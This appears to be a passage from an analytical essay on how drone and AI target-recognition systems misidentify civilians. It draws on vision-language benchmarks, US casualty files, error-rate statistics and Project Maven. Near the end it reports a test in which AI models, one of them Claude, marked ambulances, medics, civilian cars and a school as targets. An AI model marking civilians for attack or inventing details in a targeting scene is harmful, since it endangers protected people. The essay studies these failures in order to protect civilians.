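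Software could instead test the whole scene for novelty, either by comparing the features of the full image with those of the training images or by flagging pairs of objects that rarely appeared close together in training. Either check might catch the tow, but the first would also flag snow, smoke and unfamiliar villages, and the second would also flag a tank driving past a parked tractor. Such a warning could prompt an operator to look at the video, but it would not show what was unusual about the scene.

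### What vision-language models add

Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in free text, are the best reason to think this problem is temporary. *DroneGround* (2026) explains that they interpret images through language instead of fixed class labels. A model that has learned the words "tractor", "tank" and "tow" from millions of captioned pictures can combine them into "a tractor is towing a tank", even if no picture in its training set showed that. A large current model would probably describe a sharp photograph of the farm scene correctly, including the towing, which a list of boxes leaves out.

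A system that answers in free text may still be unable to describe objects it was not trained on. In the language-vision work on MSTAR, each class has one fixed caption, such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank". A model that learned only those captions would still choose from a fixed list of classes, even though it answered in sentences.

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test on military scenes, tested 43 vision-language models with questions about 10,738 satellite images. The images show launch sites, training grounds, radar facilities, ports, barracks and airports. The table gives the percentage scores for six of the tasks.

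| Task | Best model | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the relative position of two objects | 93.4 | 69.7 |
| Recognising that a named facility is absent | 99.4 | 83.5 |
| Identifying objects despite image noise | 80.0 | 53.9 |
| Inferring what a facility is for | 66.7 | 28.7 |
| Counting objects | 63.5 | 40.9 |
| Locating an object from a description | 49.9 | 4.7 |

The high score for relative position is encouraging, since a system that confused the two vehicles' positions could hardly describe a tow. But "to the left of" is a much simpler relation than "towing", and Lai and colleagues do not mention any towing scenes. The models did far worse when they had to draw a box around a described object. In a weapon, that kind of error could endanger the farmer, because software that describes the tank and the tractor correctly could still aim at the tractor.

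These results need some caution. For all five proprietary models, the published score for calculating areas is the same as the overall average, which looks like a copying error. Gemini-3-Flash had the best average but scored exactly zero for locating objects, possibly because the scoring did not accept its coordinate format. GPT-5.4, which scored highest at locating objects, also wrote the first drafts of the descriptions. The general pattern is still plausible, with the models strong on the broad content of a scene and weak on exact details. Newer models may well do better.

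### Small objects and invented details

The towing scene is easy to recognise in a close photograph but hard from far away. *DVGBench* (2026) tests whether models can find objects in drone images from indirect descriptions. The object covers less than a thousandth of the image in 18 per cent of its cases, and the models still struggle with objects that small. In a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a thousandth is about 2,070 pixels, or a square 45 pixels wide. A tank at 1 kilometre would cover about 12 by 6 pixels with the wide-angle camera described earlier, which is nearly 30 times less. *DVGBench* suggests that models could use tools to zoom in. This would help if the camera has a zoom lens, because enlarging a stored picture adds no detail.

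The viewing angle causes further errors. *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026) notes that most training pictures show objects from the ground, whereas drone images show them from overhead, at very different sizes and often crowded together. *Can Vision-Language Models Think from the Sky?* (2026) found that general models often made up counts of tiny objects such as traffic barriers, and failed to work out compass directions in pictures taken from directly overhead. Its examples include Qwen2-VL, which newer versions have replaced, so the errors may now be less common.

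An invented detail can be worse than a missing one. The models tested in *RRS-10K* were fairly good at rejecting facilities that were absent, but GPT-5.4 still got 11 per cent of those questions wrong. In the farm scene, it would be dangerous for a model to invent a crew in the tank or a rifle in the farmer's hands. Both details would fit the usual context of a tank, and an operator could not tell from a fluent sentence that the model had invented them. A leading question, such as where the tank's crew is sitting, could make such inventions more likely.

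A tank under tow should have a cold engine, so a thermal image of a moving tank with a cold engine would be a strong sign of a tow, if the model could read heat correctly. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models with about 55,000 questions on thermal images. Gemini 3 Pro was right 74 per cent of the time when asked which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest, compared with 84 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. Telling a hot engine from a cold one may be easier, because the temperature difference is much larger. But some models answered with normal body temperature, about 37 °C, regardless of the image.

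Counting people in thermal images would help a system recognise an army truck full of evacuees. On street scenes, humans miscounted by 1.73 people on average. The 38-billion-parameter version of the model InternVL 3 was off by 2.93, and the 8-billion version often answered "11" when it could not resolve the scene. Shrivastava and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen-VL 2.5, on thermal images, which reduced its average error from 3.55 to 1.85. This is close to human performance, so at least part of the weakness comes from a lack of thermal training data. *Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong gains after adding a component for thermal images to a 7-billion-parameter model.

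*Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) shows that models can choose the right option in a thermal test because of an object's shape or associations learned from visible-light images, so correct answers can overstate how well a model uses heat. Such a model might classify a moving tank as running under its own power because most moving tanks are, and be wrong when a farmer is towing one.

### The size of model that a drone can carry

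A small drone cannot carry the computers that run the largest models. The memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has, which are the values it learned in training. Each normally takes two bytes, though developers can compress it to half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. The table shows the compressed size of four Qwen3-VL models and the scores that Lai and colleagues measured for the uncompressed or remotely hosted versions.

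| Parameters | Compressed size | Average score | Counting | Relative position | Purpose of a facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 GB | 44.2 | 25.4 | 66.7 | 10.0 |
| 4 billion | 2 GB | 62.8 | 46.7 | 81.7 | 26.4 |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 67.6 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 33.3 |
| 235 billion | 118 GB | 69.6 | 56.3 | 91.0 | 48.5 |

The Jetson Orin Nano, the type of computer on Sweden's ALMA drone, has at most 8 gigabytes of memory. The 8-billion-parameter model could fit, with some room for the image and other software. Its average score is only 2 points below the largest model's, and it is better at counting. It trails by more on judging relative position and identifying what a facility is used for, which are closer to what the towing scene requires.

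Speed is another limit. If an onboard computer produces ten word fragments a second, a description of 40 fragments takes four seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 120 metres in that time, and the scene may have changed. The drone could circle while it waits, or send the picture to a larger model on the ground if jamming has not cut the radio link.

### Status that no image shows

A vision-language model can answer if asked whether the farmer is a civilian, even though a perfect description of the tow would not establish his legal status.

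*RRS-10K* shows how hard it is to judge such answers. One of its tasks is to decide whether a facility is civilian, military or dual-use. Phi-3-Vision, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, got 96.8 per cent right, whereas GPT-5.4 got 30.3 per cent, slightly below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The small model probably does not understand military sites that much better. All the images are related to the military, so a model that nearly always answered "military" might score very well. Such a model would be disastrous on a road full of evacuees, because it would label most of them military.

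The correct answers in that test are themselves judgements based on appearance and background sources. GPT-5.4 drafted the annotations using expert descriptions, and people reviewed the drafts. This method is reasonable for a radar station, whose purpose is fairly stable and often documented, but nobody could write a reliable answer key for the farmer from the picture alone. A model that replied "the image does not show his status" would be right, but a multiple-choice test without that option would mark it wrong.

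## How often such scenes and errors occur

The danger that a recognition system poses to civilians depends on how often it meets them as well as on how often it is wrong. Three rates are easy to confuse here:

- Scene rate: how often civilians do the thing in question, such as towing a tank.
- Encounter rate: the share of those scenes that a camera or weapon observes.
- Mistaken-attack rate: the share of observed scenes that end in misidentification.

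In an invented example, farmers tow 1,000 tanks in a season, drones observe 20 per cent of the tows, and 3 per cent of the observed tows end in a mistaken attack, which makes six attacks. If the army buys more drones and they observe 40 per cent of the tows, the number of attacks rises to 12, even though the farmers tow the same number of tanks and the software is the same.

Casualty counts can differ greatly between wars partly because soldiers who stop more cars have more chances to make a mistake, even if they are equally careful. In the first half of 2005, more than 500 civilians in Iraq were casualties of "escalation of force", in which soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy fire at someone who seems to threaten them. According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Larry Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, this was eight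 times the highest figure for a similar period in Afghanistan. Lewis cautions that some difference was to be expected, because traffic, roads and troop locations differed.

Most studies report the share of civilian casualties or incidents caused by misidentification, rather than any of these three rates. That share can rise while the number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes and 50 of them harm civilians, 10 through misidentification and 40 because bystanders were too close. Misidentification then accounts for 20 per cent of the harmful strikes. If more precise weapons reduce the bystander cases from 40 to 10, its share rises to 50 per cent, but there are still 10 misidentifications. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) points out that precision weapons do not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a target.

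Lewis and Ilachinski prefer to track the share of strikes that harm civilians, which falls from 5 to 2 per cent in the example. The total number of strikes can be uncertain. Small Wars Journal gives 26,227 US airstrikes in Afghanistan from 2014 to 2021, but notes that others contest the figure and that the US open-source database omitted at least 456 strikes in 2016.

Nobody can calculate what proportion of suspicious-looking civilians soldiers shot without knowing how often soldiers saw a suspicious scene and did not shoot. Those occasions are harder to count than mistaken attacks. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which Lewis wrote with Sarah Sewall of Harvard University, found that troops in Afghanistan rarely reported them. Official forms commonly covered only bad news, and the researchers learned of the restraint by talking to soldiers.

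### Clips of towed tanks

By mid-March 2022, Vice had counted only about half a dozen clips of Ukrainian farmers towing tanks, though the farmers' fame makes such scenes seem common. Judging how common they were would also require the number of vehicles that Russian troops had left within reach of a tractor. If there were 500, an invented figure, six clips would cover 1.2 per cent of them. The clips cannot show whether farmers towed six of the 500, or 60, or 300.

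A list of vehicle losses would not be enough to estimate how often such scenes occur. It would include burnt-out tanks, which may stay where they are for years, and its entries for captured vehicles might not record whether soldiers or farmers took them away. An estimate would also require finding out which vehicles could be moved and who moved them.

Viral footage is a poor sample of these tows. Somebody has to film the scene, and strangers have to enjoy the clip enough to share it. A clip of a carrier bouncing along behind a tractor while a man runs after it is likely to spread, but one of a farmer dragging a wreck off his field in the rain probably is not. Several clips may show the same tow, and fakes, like those in the collage that Reyes checked, also inflate the count.

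The clips are even less useful for estimating how often mistaken attacks occur, because farmers and their neighbours film tows that go well. If a drone had hit a tractor during a tow, the attacker might have posted the video as footage of a destroyed tank, and a search for tractors would not find it.

Two people who collect clips separately could make a better estimate. Suppose one finds 20 different tows, the other finds 15, and six appear in both collections. The first collector has found six of the second's 15, or 40 per cent. If the first collector has also found 40 per cent of all filmed tows, there were 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The method assumes that the two search independently, but both would find the famous clips, which would make the estimate too low. If this raised the overlap from six to 12, the estimate would fall to 25. The estimate would also exclude tows that nobody filmed.

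### The Pentagon's casualty files

The most detailed figures on mistaken attacks come from the US-led air war against the Islamic State. Khan used Freedom of Information Act requests and lawsuits to obtain the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The number of usable cases falls quickly from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Number | Share of an earlier stage |
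|---|---|---|
| Assessments known to exist | at least 2,866 | |
| Assessments obtained | 1,311 | 46% of those known to exist |
| Cases the military judged credible | 216 | 16% of those obtained |
| Credible cases whose sites reporters visited | 60 | 28% of credible cases |
| Sites where they located the exact impact and found witnesses | 35 | 16% of credible cases |

"Credible" means the military thought it more likely than not that a strike had harmed civilians. The reporters also visited three dozen sites from cases the military had rejected or not yet assessed. The second table compares the causes in the military's records with those the reporters found at the sites.

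| Factor | Records: cases | Records: casualties | Sites: incidents | Sites: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | no figure | 17% | nearly a third |
| Failure to detect civilians | a fifth | slightly less than a fifth | 37% | nearly three quarters |
| Secondary explosions | no figure | nearly a third | no figure | half |
| Someone entered the target area after the weapon's release | more than half | 10% | no figure | no figure |

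Hathaway and Khan make clear that the 4 per cent is a share of the 216 credible cases, or about nine of them. It does not mean that 4 per cent of strikes hit the wrong people. Khan does not state the base for the 17 per cent. If it is the 35 located sites, the figure represents six incidents, whereas the military's 4 per cent would amount to one or two.

If the 35 sites were a random sample, six cases would be compatible with a true share between about 8 and 33 per cent. The sample was not random, because the reporters needed an exact location and living witnesses. The base may also be larger than 35. The military at first rejected one of Khan's examples of misidentification, a strike on three homes in Mosul in January 2017, and acknowledged it only in September 2020.

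Hathaway and Khan attribute "nearly a third" of the deaths and injuries in incidents deemed credible to misidentification, which a reader could take to mean all 216 incidents. In the original article, the figure applies to the sites that the reporters visited. If misidentifications made up 17 per cent of the incidents and a third of the casualties, they harmed about 2.4 times as many people per incident as the other cases did. With so few incidents, one or two deadly strikes could produce that difference.

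The causes also overlap. At the visited sites, misidentification, failure to detect civilians and secondary explosions add up to more than 150 per cent of the casualties, so some people must be counted under more than one cause. Khan treats the bombing of Tokhar, which killed more than 120 people, as a failure to detect civilians, but it could also count as misidentification, because the task force took the villagers for fighters. Reclassifying this one strike would greatly change both shares.

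There are good reasons to think that 4 per cent is too low. Across the 1,311 assessments, military investigators visited only one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two cases. The forms had no specific boxes for the factors behind an error. The records also missed simpler facts. They mention dead or injured children in 27 per cent of credible cases, but the reporters found child casualties in 62 per cent of the cases they checked. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 military study, Lewis and a colleague wrote that with few troops on the ground to see who had died, one should expect US reports to undercount misidentification systematically.

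The military found 1,095 of the 1,311 reports not credible. It rejected more than half of these because it could not match them to a strike in its logs or found too many possible matches, but Khan found that many logs were incomplete or wrong. If 5 per cent of the rejected reports were real misidentifications, they would add about 55 cases to the nine in the records.

Site visits have weaknesses too. Survivors may not know that a fighter was in the next room, or may prefer not to mention him. The reporters also used their own judgement to decide when misidentification was "a major factor" and should be counted. The true share was probably higher than 4 per cent, but 17 per cent is too uncertain to use instead.

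### Afghanistan and other wars

In his 2013 paper, Lewis calls misidentification "the primary cause" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan but gives no percentage. The finding comes from his 2010 study with Sewall, and the public version of that study is heavily redacted. Lewis names only one other main cause, harm to people near a real target, and calls the remaining causes much less frequent. "Primary" should therefore mean roughly half or more, though it is unclear whether that refers to incidents or casualties.

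The figures of half and 4 per cent cover different kinds of incident. Khan's files cover airstrikes, whereas the Afghan studies also include shootings by troops on the ground. Airstrikes were the largest source of US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan until 2009, but escalation of force had overtaken them by the first half of 2010. In a checkpoint shooting, soldiers fire at the person they suspect, so if he turns out to be a harmless driver, they have by definition misidentified him. Troops on the ground can also search the car afterwards and discover the mistake, which is difficult from the air.

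*Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) quotes Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, as saying that his troops had shot an "amazing number" of people and that, to his knowledge, "none has ever proven to be a threat". He can hardly have meant everyone his troops shot, since they were fighting the Taliban. The remark makes sense if it refers to people they shot as suspected threats, such as drivers who approached too quickly. Even then, it is his impression rather than a count.

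Reliable counts of civilian casualties in Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. Sewall and Lewis found that the number caused by the coalition stayed roughly constant through 2009 and the first half of 2010 while the number of troops and operations grew, so casualties fell relative to the size of the campaign. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the efforts to protect civilians had failed.

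Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, quotes Lewis's finding that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by manned aircraft. This ratio does not give the actual rates, which could be 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, or 50 per cent and 5 per cent. It also covers every kind of civilian casualty, so it does not show that drone crews misidentified people ten times as often.

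Applying any of these shares to Ukraine, Gaza or Sudan would require new evidence. Lewis notes that US troops found identification easier during the 2003 invasion of Iraq than in Afghanistan. In Iraq they mostly faced a uniformed army that stayed away from civilian areas, while fighters in Afghanistan wore no uniforms. He lists exceptions in the 2003 invasion, including Iraqi irregulars in plain clothes. The war in Ukraine is also mainly between uniformed armies, but small drones now pursue single vehicles in places where civilians still live.

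The Ukrainian evacuations show how hard it is to calculate a rate from separate reports. According to Ukrinform, the White Angels brought more than 700 people out of one district in three months of 2025, and Vchasno counted a dozen drone attacks on armoured evacuation vehicles that year. If each trip carried four people and the unit kept the same pace all year, it would have made about 700 trips in that district, and drones would have attacked 1.7 per cent of them. But the attacks may have happened in other districts or hit other organisations' vehicles. If the drone operators had seen civilians get in, as a crew leader claimed, the misidentification rate could be zero despite the attacks.

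The American data also cover only human decisions. They show how often soldiers and analysts made mistakes with particular cameras, rules and enemies, and do not measure the performance of recognition software. A single case, such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, is not enough to calculate a rate for weapons that choose their own targets.

### Unusual conduct and everyday life

Everyday life may cause more misidentification than memorable cases such as towed tanks and armoured tractors. An informal tally of nine cases that Khan describes, alone or with Hathaway, suggests this, but neither Khan's article nor the 2013 paper gives a count that would settle the question.

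In five of the nine, people were doing something they might have done in peacetime. They were riding motorcycles, living in their homes, working at what was probably a cotton gin, loading a car for work, or standing outside a villa in Mosul and opening its gate. The Mosul strike, in September 2015, killed four civilians. Analysts had taken the opening and closing of the gate as a sign of "some access control". They had seen no weapons, but did not find that unusual because Islamic State fighters often kept theirs out of sight.

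In three more cases, people were responding to the war. One family was fleeing, villagers were sheltering together, and rescuers were hurrying to a bomb site. In the remaining case, that of the child at Ramadi, it is unclear what was going on. None of the nine cases involved civilians towing armour, escaping in an army truck or driving a tractor fitted with steel plates.

Two writers chose the nine cases as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample, and the Islamic State's territory in 2016 differed from the fields around Kharkiv in 2022. But the examples in Lewis's 2013 paper are just as ordinary. They include digging beside a road, failing to stop at a checkpoint and carrying a long-handled tool.

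According to the 2010 study, soldiers saw hostile intent in civilians who were "acting in unexpected ways", but conduct that a foreign soldier finds unexpected can be normal where it happens. Lewis argues that local troops may be better at telling real hostile intent from behaviour that is normal in the area. Similarly, a scene missing from the training images may be rare in the world, or only rare where the developers took their pictures.

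### Armed civilians and the limits of a perfect detector

A detector can recognise rifles very well and still point mostly at civilians. In an invented example, a drone passes over 20 fighters with rifles, 60 civilians with rifles and 300 civilians with long tools such as rakes. Its software flags 90 per cent of the rifles and mistakes 5 per cent of the tools for rifles:

alarms = 0.9 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.05 × 300 = 18 + 54 + 15 = 87

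Only 18 of the 87 alarms, or 21 per cent, are fighters, even though the software labels 357 of the 380 people's objects correctly, an accuracy of 94 per cent. If a developer truthfully advertised that accuracy, a soldier could easily take it to mean that an alarm is 94 per cent likely to be a fighter.

A perfect rifle detector would flag all 80 rifles and none of the tools. It would find two more fighters and remove the 15 false alarms caused by tools, but only 20 of its 80 alarms, or 25 per cent, would be for fighters. The table shows how the result depends on who is present.

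| Fighters with rifles | Civilians with rifles | Civilians with tools | Alarms that are fighters, ordinary detector | Alarms that are fighters, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 300 | 18 of 87 (21%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| 20 | 10 | 300 | 18 of 42 (43%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| 20 | 60 | 3,000 | 18 of 222 (8%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 0 of 69 | 0 of 60 |

Better recognition helps most in the third row, where tools cause most of the alarms, and it raises the share of alarms that are fighters from 8 to 25 per cent. It makes little difference in the first row, because most of the civilians flagged there have rifles. The last row could be a village after the fighters have left, where every alarm is a civilian however good the detector is.

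To use this calculation in a real war, an army would need to know how many local civilians carry rifles outdoors, which is much harder to find out than how many households own one. It would also need to know how many fighters are in the area, which can change overnight. An army using last month's numbers may rely on the second row of the table when the last row already applies.

### How many tests it takes to claim a low error rate

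Suppose a developer wants to claim that a system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 per cent of towing scenes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent scenes right in a row is (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 scenes, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore pass all 300 tests less than one time in 20, which statisticians commonly accept as sufficient for the claim. The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three:

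highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

The rule works well for 30 trials or more, and the exact formula gives the figure for smaller tests.

| Independent trials, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is roughly the test a developer could have run with the towing clips that Vice had counted by mid-March 2022. Even if a detector had handled all six correctly, its error rate could plausibly have been as high as 39 per cent. A single error also makes the test much longer. With one error in 300 trials, the highest plausible rate is about 1.6 per cent, and the developer would need about 475 trials in total, without a second error, to claim a rate below 1 per cent.

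The trials have to be independent. A ten-second video may contain 300 frames, but they all show the same tow, so the video counts as roughly one trial. Computer-generated scenes have a similar problem when they all reuse the same model of a tractor.

A mixed test can also hide a high error rate for one type of scene. Suppose the developer tests 15 examples each of 20 types of scene, including tows, evacuations and armoured tractors, and the system gets all 300 right. If the mix matches what the system will meet in use, the overall error rate is probably below 1 per cent. But only 15 of the scenes were tows, so the error rate for tows could be as high as 18 per cent. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent for each of the 20 types would take 6,000 scenes, 300 of each. For the 950 combinations of objects and relations in the earlier example of a 20-class library, it would take 285,000.

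No developer is likely to stage 285,000 scenes, and even that many would prove little about conditions the tests left out. For example, 300 tows filmed in summer do not support a claim about tows in snow. The rule is still useful because it lets a buyer compare a manufacturer's claim with the number of tests behind it.

### Whether rare scenes matter

One could argue from these numbers that each scene is too rare to deserve much attention. Khan reports that American forces carried out more than 50,000 airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years. The files contain nine misidentifications, and the total would be about 20 if the assessments that the military did not release contained them at the same rate. That would be four in every 10,000 strikes, or about 16 using the 17 per cent from the site visits. On this view, developers should work on common problems such as smoke,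 trees and poor cameras, and leave farmers with tanks to the operator's judgement.

The calculation understates the rate of mistaken attacks. The 50,000 strikes include Afghanistan, which the files do not cover, and the 20 cases exclude reports that the military wrongly rejected. More importantly, dividing by all strikes does not measure the danger to civilians in such a scene. If an air force observed 40 families fleeing in convoy and attacked four of them, the mistaken-attack rate for such families would be 10 per cent, even if it carried out thousands of other strikes without misidentifying anyone.

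The other reading is that each kind of scene is rare but the scenes are common as a group. Suppose there are 50 kinds of misleading civilian scene, that each appears in one of every 1,000 observations, and that no two appear in the same observation. A drone unit that makes 100 observations a day would have about a 10 per cent chance each day of seeing any one kind, such as a towed tank. Counting all 50 kinds, it would see about five misleading scenes a day on average, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 per cent.

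Lewis's experience in Afghanistan supports this reading. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* summarises his account that from 2006 to 2009 the US military investigated each incident, changed its guidance and promised that it would not happen again, yet similar incidents kept happening. This was not for lack of investigations, since the US military carried out thousands of assessments and administrative investigations of civilian casualties over 18 years, according to War on the Rocks. Lewis and Ilachinski later analysed several thousand incidents together and found recurring patterns that an investigator with a single file would have struggled to see.

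Anything becomes common if the category is wide enough. "Civilians doing something misleading" covers a farmer, a funeral and a photographer, and knowing that this category is large does not help anyone design a detector. The cases therefore have to be grouped by the cause of the error. A tractor, a combine harvester and a home-made cart may all get the label "truck" because the class library has no civilian machines, so one change could help with all three. A towed tank belongs in a different group because its label is already right.

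With that condition, the second reading fits everyday behaviour and lookalikes better, because the same few causes recur in the American cases. The first reading may well be correct over a whole war, but only for towed tanks, and even there an average can mislead because tows are not spread evenly over time. If farmers tow 300 tanks in a year, the average is less than one a day. If 240 of those tows take place in the month after an army retreats, the average for that month is eight a day, in an area where the other side's drones may still be searching for the vehicles the army left behind.

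## What people, machines and rules of use do to the error

Relying on operators to judge when farmers are towing tanks works only if they notice what the software has missed and have time to act on it. People have one clear advantage over the software, which is general knowledge. Someone who has never seen a tractor tow a tank can still work out what is happening, because they know what tractors and cables are for and what farmers do. Whether they can use that knowledge depends on what is on their screen and how many other targets are waiting.

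### General knowledge and fear

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, has long argued that machines lack the common sense needed to tell civilians from fighters. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello made a similar point with the example of soldiers searching a family's home, who have to tell frightened relatives from attackers. The soldiers can do this because they know how parents and children behave when strangers burst in, knowledge that a list of boxes labelled "person" does not contain. The ICRC's 2019 paper warns that machines have no understanding of context and so make mistakes "that a human never would".

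Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that machines could do better than soldiers in some situations because they need not fire out of fear or haste. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in six seconds. A soldier who first sees it 100 metres away and has to stop it at least 50 metres away has three seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber. A robot guarding an otherwise empty road could wait all six seconds, because losing a robot is acceptable, and the car might brake in that time.

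This advantage is smaller when the robot is protecting people, since waiting puts them at risk. People can also make errors when they are in no physical danger, as the drone crew in Nevada did when it misread the convoy in Uruzgan.

Sharkey and Arkin were concerned with different errors, and each is more convincing about some scenes than others. Waiting could protect a herder who carries a rifle to guard his animals, because a robot that fires only when shot at does not have to work out whether he is a civilian. But waiting alone would not protect the farmer towing a tank, because a machine can observe the tow for an hour and still report a tank. It would also have to take the cable and the tractor into account.

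### How well Maven recognises things

The US military's Project Maven has the longest public record of any programme that uses recognition software to find targets. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to search drone video for objects. The name now covers the recognition models and the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines the models' detections with other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced the computer vision models, while another Pentagon office paid for the platform.

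Reports of Project Maven's accuracy vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that, a week into the first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on Maven, says the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Both accounts can be right if the trials took place in easier conditions.

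The best-known comparison of machine and human accuracy comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times refers only to "objects", so the figures are not necessarily about tanks.

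Single accuracy figures also combine errors that have different consequences for a farmer. Suppose one system finds 60 of 100 tanks and never calls a tractor a tank, while another finds 84 tanks but also labels 10 of 100 tractors as tanks. The second system finds more tanks but puts farmers at risk. A single accuracy figure for Maven does not show which kind of system it is.

Maven's models may have improved since then. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the programme has improved them to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The agency gives no test results with this claim, and it has an interest in promoting its own product.

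*Point, click, destroy* reports that in Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Failure to recognise a wrecked tank could protect a farmer who is towing it off his field. If developers fix this by adding wrecks to the training images for "tank", they increase his risk. They could avoid this by giving wrecks their own class, but training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, far more than the few early clips of farmers towing armour could supply.

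Operators cannot rely on the software's confidence ratings to identify its errors. An experimental US Air Force system was right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, although its confidence rating was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

Newer general-purpose models contain much more information about the world, but a 2026 test by the research institute Vals AI suggests that they do not reliably use it to protect civilians. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the institute gave 14 models about 200 camera views of a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine, along with real drone footage. Some models repeatedly marked as targets civilian cars, ambulances and medics who were treating the wounded. Models also failed to recognise that journalists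 in marked vests and soldiers with their hands up were protected.

The institute also showed the models satellite images of a primary school in Minab, Iran, which a US missile hit on 28 February 2026, killing at least 168 people according to UN and Iranian officials. One image showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of the regular trials. Vals AI cautions that the study does not measure accuracy in real combat, for which such models are still too slow. Asking a model to mark military targets may also make it more likely to mark something as one.

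People made much the same mistake in the real attack. The school stood next to a naval site of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was inside its perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that the US command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed people rather than AI, but according to Albeu, Bloomberg reported that excessive reliance on Maven also played a role. A person with general knowledge would recognise a school in a recent picture, but that does not help if he approves coordinates from an old file.

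### The car at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe Maven's part in an attack about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

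A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from their jobs as labourers at an olive press. They had bought coffee and were eating pumpkin seeds when helicopters attacked. His friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

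If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was a person's decision to treat a vehicle near the raid as a threat. Better detection may even have led to the men's deaths, because they might have driven on unharmed if nobody had noticed their vehicle.

The Barisha case is limited evidence about human judgement, because the commander had troops nearby to protect and may have known more about the vehicle than the detection showed. If Manson's account is accurate, the case still shows that a person in the chain of decision does not necessarily act as a check on the software and may simply act on what it detects.

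### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Its models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. For each period, the analysis uses the lowest number of civilian deaths that Airwars' records support. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike in the table are the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

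| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

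The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The shares were about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five), and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The number of deaths per strike is even less stable, because a single bomb on a crowded house can change it considerably.

Both increases also have other explanations. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

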